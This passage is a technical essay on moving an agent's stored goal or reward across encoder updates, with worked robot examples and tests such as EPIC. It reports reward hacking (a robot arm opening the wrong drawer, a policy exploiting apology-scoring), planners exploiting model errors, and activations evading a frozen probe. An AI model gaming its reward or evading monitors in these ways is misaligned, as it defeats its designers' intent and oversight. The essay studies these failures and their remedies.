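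Fitted maps often failed to restore the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds in 27 tests. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test with a regularised linear map, and in 13 with a rotation. They got better results from a simpler repair, which was to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them reached it. In the nine tests of their first phase, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

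The robot's engineers could reset their similarity threshold in the same way, using stored observations of cups that are not on the shelf. This controls how often the robot wrongly detects success. To measure how often it fails to detect success, they would need observations of cups that are on the shelf.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the position its activations come from. In *Represented but misread* (2026), authorship probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they used activations at the words of the text, but only partly when they used activations at the position where the model forms its answer. A new version may represent a text much as before but use that representation differently, so a probe at the answer position can fail while one at the text still works.

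Steering is a more demanding test, since the vector has to change what the model does. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them unchanged between versions of the same model. It reported that base models given vectors from instruction-tuned or mathematical versions gained 28% to 74% as much as they did from their own vectors. An unchanged vector can therefore keep its general effect but lose much of its strength.

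A fitted map can carry a steering vector between models with different numbers of dimensions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) did this within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, and in most cases the mapped vectors had effects similar to the originals. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits an affine map from a small model to a larger one and converts the steering vector v to Av + p. If v is a difference between two activations, though, the offset p ought to cancel:

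(Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂) = Av

Engineers who copy the method should therefore compare both versions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds useful controls. It fits a rotation on one set of concepts, steers with others, and compares the result with a random direction and a rotation fitted on wrongly matched concepts. Without such controls, it is hard to tell whether the map carried the concept across or a push in almost any direction would have had a similar effect.

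Developers who have lost the examples that defined a concept can use the anchors described earlier instead, if they kept them. *Cross-Family Universality* describes a concept direction by its relation to a set of anchor inputs and averages that description over several models. It then rebuilds the direction in a new model from the anchors' activations alone, so it needs no labelled examples for that model.

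Nearly all of these tests use the direction to observe or steer a model that has already been trained. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that when a frozen probe's score is the training objective, the model's activations can cross the probe's boundary within a few steps.

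## How a moved goal can come to mean something else

Engineers can map a stored goal into a new encoder's space with almost no error, and the goal can still represent something its designers never intended. A low alignment error shows only that the old and new vectors correspond on the inputs the engineers tested. The old vector may have been wrong from the start, the new encoder may split or merge the situations the goal covers, and the agent may seek out states where the map fails. A larger update can also replace the terms used in the agent's model of the world.

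### A broken cup on the shelf

Suppose the household robot gets another new encoder, this time with three outputs. The old encoder gave every cup on the shelf the same vector, but the new one separates intact cups from broken ones.

| Observation | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Intact cup on shelf | (1, 0) | (0, 0.707, 0.707) |
| Broken cup on shelf | (1, 0) | (0, 0.707, −0.707) |
| Cup on floor | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

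The engineers can fit a backward map that has no error on these observations:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1.414 x₂, x₁)

It leaves out the third coordinate, so it maps both an intact cup on the shelf and a broken one to (1, 0), the stored goal. The robot therefore gets the same reward for either. If dropping the cup onto the shelf is quicker than placing it there, a planner that also takes time into account will drop it. The old robot's reward was also the same for both cups, but the new robot's goal leaves out damage that its encoder can detect.

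A forward map has only one output for the old vector (1, 0), and the output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the new vectors paired with that old vector. If intact and broken cups are equally common in the paired samples, the goal moves to (0, 0.707, 0), whose cosine similarity to each is 0.707. A robot that needs a similarity of 0.95 to count its goal as reached will not count either kind of cup as success. The state that best fits this goal is one that the encoder places between intact and broken, perhaps a cup whose damaged side faces away from the camera.

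The result depends on the mix of samples. If 90% of the cups on the shelf are intact, the goal moves to (0, 0.707, 0.566), with a similarity of 0.99 to an intact cup and 0.11 to a broken one. The goal now effectively requires an intact cup, although nobody chose that requirement. The forward fit at least gives a warning, because with equal numbers of intact and broken cups it leaves an average squared error of 0.5 on cups on the shelf. The backward fit leaves no error.

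If the developers kept the goal photo and it shows an intact cup, re-encoding it gives (0, 0.707, 0.707), which is probably what they wanted. But re-encoding also captures everything else the new encoder distinguishes in the photo, so a photo of a red cup can become a goal about red cups. Developers can reduce this risk by using several goal photos that vary in whatever doesn't matter, or by training a reward head on labelled examples from both sides of the new distinction. Side-information saved with the old embedding might record that the cup was intact, but it wouldn't show whether the developers cared about that.

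An update can also merge what the old encoder separated. If the new encoder gives the same vector to a cup in the middle of the shelf and one at its edge, no map or retrained head can separate them. The developers then have to train the new encoder further or keep the old one for the reward.

Real encoders differ in which details they group together. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) examined nearest neighbours in large collections of captioned images. For a photo of a car, the image encoder returned a car in the same pose. For the caption, the language model returned a caption about the same car model, whatever the pose. A goal moved from the image encoder to the language model would therefore distinguish car models but no longer poses. Ordinary encoder updates should change a goal's meaning less, since pairs of encoders for the same kind of data kept a stable level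 of agreement as the collection grew.

### Mistakes that compatibility preserves

Suppose the old encoder also gave a white bowl on the shelf the vector (1, 0) because it could not tell the bowl from a cup, but the new encoder can tell them apart. A perfect backward map still sends the bowl to (1, 0), since that is its old vector in the paired samples. An alignment test counts this as a success because it compares mapped vectors with old ones, so reproducing the old encoder's errors scores as well as reproducing its correct answers.

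Training for compatibility can also pass on old errors. Experiments on distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, suggest how strong this effect can be. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) gave students the same architecture and starting weights as their teachers. They measured how much more often a student agreed with its teacher than control networks did, separately for the teacher's right and wrong answers.

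On one image collection, the teachers got 99.98% of their training images right, so their outputs contained few mistakes for students to copy. The students' agreement on wrong answers rose by only about 0.2%. Teachers trained on randomly altered images got 84% of the training images right, although they did better on new images. Their students' agreement on wrong answers rose by about 12%, far more than on right ones.

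Part of this asymmetry is hard to avoid. Two good networks already agree on most inputs that the teacher gets right, because both give the true answer, so training a student to imitate the teacher increases agreement mainly on the teacher's errors. The effect was also small or absent in several of the experiments, and these networks were classifiers or small language models rather than search encoders. But *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that a student may even amplify the bias that remains in a partly corrected teacher.

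*Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) proposes that a new encoder inherit selectively from the old one. Its compatibility loss gives less weight to images for which the old classifier spread its probability over many classes. A small network also converts the old gallery vectors towards the new space. In a landmark search where the old encoder scored 18.93%, the selective loss raised the cross-test score from 21.12% to 22.56%. With both queries and gallery from the new encoder, the score rose from 24.55% to 25.00%, closer to the unconstrained encoder's 25.58%.

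Such weighting removes only the errors the old classifier was unsure about. If it labeled the bowl "cup on shelf" with high confidence, the bowl keeps its full weight. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes a similar objection to filtering a teacher's outputs by confidence, because the goal is still to imitate the teacher. A more direct remedy is to let correct labels override the old vectors wherever they conflict, which requires someone to look at the cases where the old reward and the new encoder disagree.

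One argument for keeping old errors is that developers who have watched a robot for a year know its mistakes, but don't yet know those of a freshly trained reward head. This argument holds only if the robot keeps doing roughly what it did before. A robot that rarely handled bowls could be rewarded for them by mistake without much harm, but a more capable one may find bowls easier to grip than cups and pick them up instead.

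### States that score well because the map is wrong

People submit search photos for reasons unrelated to the map, so a badly mapped region affects only the queries that happen to land there. An agent, by contrast, compares many possible futures and chooses the one with the best score. A future can score well because it is good or because an error in the map raises its score, so choosing the best score favours errors of this kind as well as good futures.

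Suppose a planner scores 9,000 equally good plans, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. A test on randomly chosen plans would find no bias, but the highest score will be about 3.8 standard deviations too high. The planner needs to rank its candidates correctly, and *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that a low average prediction error does not guarantee this.

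Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in planners that use distance to a goal embedding. In one task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The planner is built on the world model DINO-WM and searches much as V-JEPA 2-AC's does, trying 300 action sequences per round and keeping the best 30. Tian and colleagues ran it on 148 problems and executed the current plan after every round.

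The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The cause was an error in the training data. In the stored positions, the agent moved one unit for each unit of action, but in the video frames it moved two. The world model learned both rates and still had a normal validation loss. The planner exploited this conflict by choosing action sequences with actions that were too large. After fine-tuning on corrected positions, the success rate was 82%, and the final plan failed on only 5% of the problems solved earlier.

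Inspecting the predicted embeddings did not help identify failing plans. The model's predicted end state for a failing plan was nearly always as close to the training data as a real frame was. Distance to the nearest training example separated failing plans from successful ones no better than chance.

Over-optimisation is not inevitable. In six of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems solved earlier. In the other seven, it failed on 14% to 68%. Replanning also helps. When the Wall agent stopped each search after ten rounds and could make a second plan from wherever the first had left it, it succeeded 88% of the time.

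Tian and colleagues' own remedy checks a plan's actions as well as its predicted outcome. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total action between them. If the estimate differs from the planned action, the plan is penalized. On Wall, this raised the success rate of a single search from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. It added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where they measured it. It did not significantly improve the six planners that were already sound.

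These errors came from the world model's predictor, not from a map between encoders. But a planner that scores futures through a map minimises one combined number, so it can exploit any error that lowers that number, including errors in the map. The remedy wouldn't catch a badly mapped goal, because the actions in a plan that really ends with a broken cup on the shelf agree with its predicted states. SAPS agents crashed in LunarLander after small alignment errors, even though no agent there had trained against the map.

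### Opening the wrong drawer

Reward heads and other learned rewards have the same weakness during training, when the agent's behaviour adapts to the reward over thousands of attempts. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has followed an instruction. The table compares the resulting changes in outcomes, in percentage points, with those under other rewards. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong one in 14.1%.

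| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Someone who watched only the success rate would have approved the Robometer run. The reward model had also looked accurate beforehand, because it scored the successful attempt above the failed one in 85% of pairs. But in most of the failed attempts, the robot had achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher in only 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. It could barely distinguish the two drawers, which was not visible in the overall accuracy.

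Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises reward but also penalises departures from the original behaviour, the probability of each attempt ends up proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts, and the relative growth is proportional to the difference. The average reward was 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and 0.32 overall. The differences are 0.32 and 0.29, so both outcomes should grow at nearly the same relative rate. The wrong drawer didn't need to score higher than the right one, only higher than doing nothing useful.

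Luo and colleagues applied the rule to nine studies, and it correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all of them. They made seven of these predictions before training. In one test with coloured cubes, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. The drawer effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

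Training more gently only slowed the growth of these failures. Correcting the images worked better. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues put every object the instruction had not named back in its starting place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. An attempt that had opened the wrong drawer then showed no progress. This method needs a simulator during training, but the resulting behaviour transferred to the physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of trials.

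Sometimes the agent doesn't improve at all. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that learned an assembly task from a vision–language model's judgements. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language-model case in which the reward model had learned to score answers containing apologies highly, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that a learned reward can have a low average error and still lead to a policy far from the best one.

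An encoder update can introduce this problem into a system that had been safe, because the new map or head makes errors on different inputs from the old one, and further training or planning can lead the system to those inputs.

### Translating a goal between two models of the world

The updates described above change the vectors that stand for situations. An agent can also replace its model of which situations exist. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. If the agent's goal refers to things in the old ontology that the new one lacks, the agent faces an ontological crisis. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by its designers as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may contain no clearly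 defined atoms, so the definition would no longer apply.

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models must have the same actions and readings.

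The old goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a function φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function is then U∘φ, which means translating the new state and taking the average of the old utilities:

(U∘φ)(s₁) = Σ φ(s₀ | s₁) U(s₀)

The sum runs over the old states s₀. To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a translation in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two should let each model simulate the other. One can predict what an action does in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. This gives the prediction φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. The translations should also preserve sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁.

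De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when Q predicts the distribution P perfectly and grows as Q gets worse. The quantity to minimise is

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the last two terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

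The test case is a corridor. In the old model it has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and its sensor reports whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the others. Then the agent learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. It got stuck in several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

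| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translated utility is 1 for the fifth cell and 0 for the rest, so the agent should still go to the right end. This matches intuition, and no one had to specify which cells correspond.

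The method is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Moving right from new cell 3 takes the agent to new cell 4, but the route through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.36 and gives cell 5 about 0.5. If the original goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the translated utility would be 1 for new cell 4 and about 0.5 for new cell 3. The method worked well for the right end because a distinct sensor reading identifies it.

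Like a backward map, de Blanc's φ translates from the new representation to the old one, and U∘φ corresponds to applying an old reward head to mapped embeddings. Engineers fit a backward map to paired samples, while φ relies on shared actions and sensor readings. It can therefore match states by what happens next, without a list of corresponding observations. It also outputs a distribution, so it can represent uncertainty about new cell 3, where an ordinary map returns one vector.

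But φ shares the backward map's main limit. If it translates "intact cup on shelf" and "broken cup on shelf" into the same old state, both get the same utility. Two states with identical readings and consequences also remain indistinguishable, even if the designers care about the difference. De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and needs too much computation for large models, and leaves open how to handle changed sensors, different time steps and continuous states. Modern world models have continuous states, and an encoder update often comes with a new camera.

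### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

The new model may also contain nothing that the goal can be translated into. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the description in a utility function may match no structure in the agent's learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The general difficulty is called the ontology identification problem. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes it as the problem of connecting goals to models so that changing the model doesn't change what the goal brings about.

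The standard illustration comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started. It describes an agent with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The designers can define diamond in a way that seems precise, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but they may not know what carbon is ultimately made of. Even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it.

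Suppose the designers know only the physics of 1900 and allow the agent to consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The agent then observes quantum effects. No universe it can consider contains quantum fields, so its best explanation is a gigantic computer, built of indivisible atoms, that simulates them. Its utility function counts carbon atoms in the universe that contains the computer, so the agent tries to make diamonds in that universe and ignores the carbon around it.

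A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms are "really" nuclei with six protons and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known formula that produces it in general. It predicts that the problem will appear well before an agent discovers new physics, as soon as the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. An encoder update is this kind of change in representation.

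Rebinding can raise questions of value as well as fact. Once the agent's model includes neutrons, the agent has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some of a person's mental abilities but not others. The broken cup is a smaller example. The old goal doesn't determine whether it counts, because the question never came up with the old encoder.

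A comment at the end of the page objects that the problem arises only because the designers in the example write their goal directly into one particular model. If the agent instead learned what "diamond" means from its observations, it could repeat that learning process after its model changed. For an encoder update, this means keeping the labelled examples and training a new reward head, which is easier than translating the old one. However, this doesn't settle how to treat carbon-14 unless the examples include some.

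Pärnpuu argues that the name covers several problems of unequal difficulty. In some cases the new model only adds detail, and each old term can be defined in new ones. In others, many different arrangements can fit the same old term, or the two models share no terms. The context can also change while the level of detail stays the same, as with a pointing finger that is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. Pärnpuu adds that the issue had not yet become a practical one, because programmers could always intervene by hand. Developers intervene in this way when they re-encode a robot's goal photos.

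### Do capable encoders converge on the same concepts?

This would matter less if good encoders all learned the same concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they were trained on. If that is right, a capable new encoder will have a counterpart for most of what a goal refers to, and finding it should get easier over time.

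*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but sees no agreement on what networks converge to. One reason for optimism is that vec2vec translated between text encoders without any paired samples. The most relevant evidence for agents comes from *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same kind of predictor on different frozen image encoders. During training, predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to one built on DINOv2, but a predictor built on ResNet, an older type of network, did not.

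They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained networks to convert between them. In a maze task, a combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP layers reached 90% of goals, compared with 100% for each original. On the harder Wall task, it reached 62%, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals, so the shared structure was not enough to preserve performance there, even between good models. When the first layers came from the MAE predictor, success on Wall fell to 2% or less.

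Critics question how much of the measured agreement is real. Gröger and colleagues corrected for two sources of bias. Similarity scores for unrelated embeddings rise with the number of dimensions, and reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the scores further. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), which suggests that shared architecture accounts for much of the similarity.

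A flexible enough map can also make unrelated embeddings match. If 768 embeddings in a 768-dimensional space are linearly independent, a linear map can send them exactly to any 768 targets, including random ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore argues that a claim of convergence means little unless it specifies which maps are allowed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical argument that alignment may reflect spurious correlation unless something determines what a representation is about. For example, the robot's old vector (1, 0) could stand for "cup on shelf" or "cup or bowl on shelf". If the old encoder mistakes bowls for cups, a second encoder that makes the same mistake would match it perfectly.

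Koepke and colleagues tested how fine-grained the agreement is. An image encoder and a language model shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours when the dataset had 1,024 captioned images, and 0.8% when it had 15 million. The two models agreed on broad categories but organised the details within each category differently.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that global convergence remains an open question. They argue that some of the rival studies use stricter tests than others, so the same pair of models can pass one test and fail another. They trace part of Gröger and colleagues' negative result to how the correction treats the best match over many layers. They also show that the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so at least part of the drop Koepke and colleagues found comes from testing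 at a finer scale.

Stored goals often depend on fine details. There is good evidence that encoders agree broadly, which should be enough to keep "shelf" apart from "floor". A goal that depends on whether the cup is intact, or how close it stands to the edge, needs finer agreement, for which the evidence is weak. Even perfect agreement between two encoders would not show whether the designers would accept a broken cup.

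## Testing a moved goal before the agent uses it

A test of a moved goal needs states that people have labelled, as well as a comparison of the two encoders. Engineers can run it in five steps:

1. Measure how far the embeddings of fixed inputs have moved.
2. Score labelled states with the old and the moved objective.
3. Compare the two reward functions as wholes.
4. Let an agent pursue the moved objective in a sandbox.
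5. Keep the old encoder for comparison and rollback.

### How far the embeddings moved

The first step uses the fixed set of source records that the owner runs through every encoder version. For each record, the engineers compare the old embedding a with the new embedding b, or with g(b) if they have a backward map g. Four measures are useful:

- movement, 1 − cos(g(b), a)
- the length ratio ‖g(b)‖ / ‖a‖, since cosine similarity ignores length
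- the change in similarity between two records, |cos(b₁, b₂) − cos(a₁, a₂)|, which needs no map
- neighbour overlap, the share of a record's ten nearest neighbours that stay the same

The cup examples show why measuring movement alone is not enough to test a moved goal. When the new encoder swaps the two coordinates, every record moves by 1 if there is no map, but the similarity between records doesn't change, so nothing is lost if the developers move the goal too. With the three-output encoder that separates intact from broken cups, the backward map leaves no movement, but the similarity between an intact and a broken cup on the shelf falls from 1 to 0. Pairs that change this much are the ones to show to the goal's designers.

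If nothing has moved, the encoder is probably the same, which is useful to confirm when a provider may have updated it without notice. If something has moved, these measures show where to look, but not whether the movement affects the goal.

### A small error at the threshold

Suppose the robot counts its goal as reached when the cosine similarity is at least 0.90, which allows an angle of up to 25.8 degrees. If the backward map has an error of 10 degrees, its cosine error is only 1 − cos 10° = 0.015, which looks negligible.

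The effect on the score depends on the direction of the error. If a state lies at an angle θ from the goal, the error is ε, and φ is the angle between the error and the direction of the goal, the new score is

cos θ cos ε + sin θ sin ε cos φ

| State | Correct score | Error away from the goal | Sideways error | Error towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success at 20° | 0.940 | 0.866 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
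| True failure at 30° | 0.866 | 0.766 | 0.853 | 0.940 |

An error away from the goal turns the success into a failure, and an error towards it turns the failure into a success. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is almost entirely perpendicular to the direction of the goal, so it changes neither decision. But a map's errors can be systematic, and a planner that searches for high scores will favour states where the error points towards the goal.

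If the map can be wrong by up to 10 degrees, the robot could misjudge any state whose correct score is between 0.811 and 0.962. The engineers can count how many labelled states fall in that range. They could also raise the threshold to just above 0.962, which would rule out false successes as long as no error exceeds 10 degrees. The robot would then usually fail to recognise the true success at 20 degrees, so raising the threshold makes sense only if a false success is much worse than a missed one.

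### Scoring labelled states

In the second step, people label source observations as successes or failures. These observations must not have been used to fit the map or set the threshold, and they should include many near misses. The engineers score each one with the old encoder and old goal, and again with the new encoder and moved goal.

Testers should count false and missed successes separately, and inspect every negative flip. Even if none of 300 randomly chosen near misses passes as a success, the true false-success rate for near misses could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no errors in 300 trials about 5% of the time.

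A planner also depends on how the objective ranks the states that fall short of success. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) with the ranking that a reward gives. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), the formula for a set of pairs is

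(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order oppositely. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a person prefers an intact cup on the shelf to a broken one there, and prefers both to a cup on the floor. The moved goal gives the two cups on the shelf the same score, above that of the cup on the floor. Then P = 2, Q = 0, X = 1 and Y = 0, and the coefficient is 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. The coefficient is high even though the reward is the same whether or not the robot broke the cup, so the engineers need to look at the individual pairs too.

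Research on language models suggests caution in relying on this step alone. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports rank correlations from −0.4 to 0.4 between pairwise tests such as RewardBench and best-of-N results, where a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its newer benchmark strongly predicts best-of-N results, but that reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family. A moved goal should therefore also be tested with the planner or policy that will use it.

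*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) attributes such failures partly to the reward model scoring the current policy's outputs during training, which can differ substantially from those in the benchmark. Relying on average scores also contributes. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations indicate later performance better than averages do.

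### EPIC

Two reward functions can give different rewards for every move and still have the same best policy, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. The best policy doesn't change if all rewards are doubled, or if potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ is any bounded function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

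Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that leaves out these differences. First, it replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. This removes any shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

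√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The formula simplifies when the reward r(s′) depends only on the state the agent reaches, as with similarity to a goal embedding. If r̄ is the average reward, the terms in the brackets add up to γr̄ − r̄ − γr̄ = −r̄, so the adjusted reward is r(s′) − r̄. EPIC then depends only on the correlation between the old and new scores, which the engineers can compute from a list of scored states.

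EPIC can also miss a change in which outcomes pass a threshold. If the moved goal lowers every score by 0.05, the EPIC distance is 0, but the true success that used to score 0.940 now scores 0.890 and fails the threshold. If the agent earns its reward by passing a threshold, the engineers should compare the pass-or-fail decisions instead of the raw scores. If a planner adds the goal score to other terms, such as time or energy, they should compare the totals, because rescaling only one term can change the best plan.

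A low EPIC distance limits the regret, the amount of old reward the agent loses by following the best policy for the new reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the old reward. K, which is at least 1, measures how well the sample covers the agent's behaviour. For every transition, K times its frequency in the sample must be at least its frequency under either best policy. If the sample omits a transition that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the guarantee does not hold.

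Even with good coverage, the guarantee is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 with a typical size of 0.5, γ = 0.99 and K = 1, a distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 8 out of a possible 100. At a distance of 0.125, the limit reaches 100, so the guarantee no longer rules out any possible loss.

### Low distances that misled

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from random movement, from an expert and from a mixture of the two. They then trained new agents on each reward and measured their return under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

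| Reward used in training | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
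| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a low distance went with a good return. Gleave and colleagues built the last reward to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the agent, on the opposite side of the wall. Random movement rarely reaches it, and the expert almost never does because its path doesn't pass nearby. The distance was therefore low on both samples, but agents trained on the reward did very badly. A backward map that is inaccurate in one region could likewise have a low distance and still lead to a badly performing agent.

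The EPIC distance depends heavily on the sample, as the household robot shows. Suppose people accept only intact cups on the shelf, while the moved goal also accepts broken ones. In a sample of 500 cups on the floor, 495 intact cups on the shelf and 5 broken cups on the shelf, the distance between the people's labels and the moved goal is 0.07. The preference-based reward in the table has about the same distance, and it trained good agents. If the shelf instead holds 250 intact and 250 broken cups, the distance is 0.46. If the engineers compared the moved goal with the old reward instead of the labels, the distance would be 0 in both cases, because the old robot accepted broken cups too.

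Missing transitions cause another error when a reward depends on the change from one state to the next. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) generated rewards that differed only by shaping, so EPIC's adjusted reward should have been the same for all of them. It was the same when the sample included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about 33% of transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the adjustment requires values for transitions outside a learned reward's training data, where those values are inaccurate. A reward that depends only on the state reached avoids both problems because it needs no averages over transitions.

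Even with good coverage, distance may not predict training success. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid using CLIP's similarity to sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward. Across four CLIP models of increasing size, the EPIC distance between this reward and human labels of goal and non-goal states fell steadily, but the success rate was 0% for all except the largest model.

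*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relationship between EPIC distance to the benchmark's own reward and benchmark score when language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots. The rank correlation was −0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another. Part of the reason may be that EPIC removes shaping, which doesn't change the best policy but can determine whether an agent finds it in the training time available.

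### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's guarantee compares the loss with the size of the reward, ‖R‖₂, when it should compare it with how much the agent could gain or lose through its behaviour. A reward can contain large numbers that the agent cannot influence, so a loss that is small relative to ‖R‖₂ may be most of what the agent could gain or lose.

Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances use the environment in which the agent acts. One version replaces each reward with

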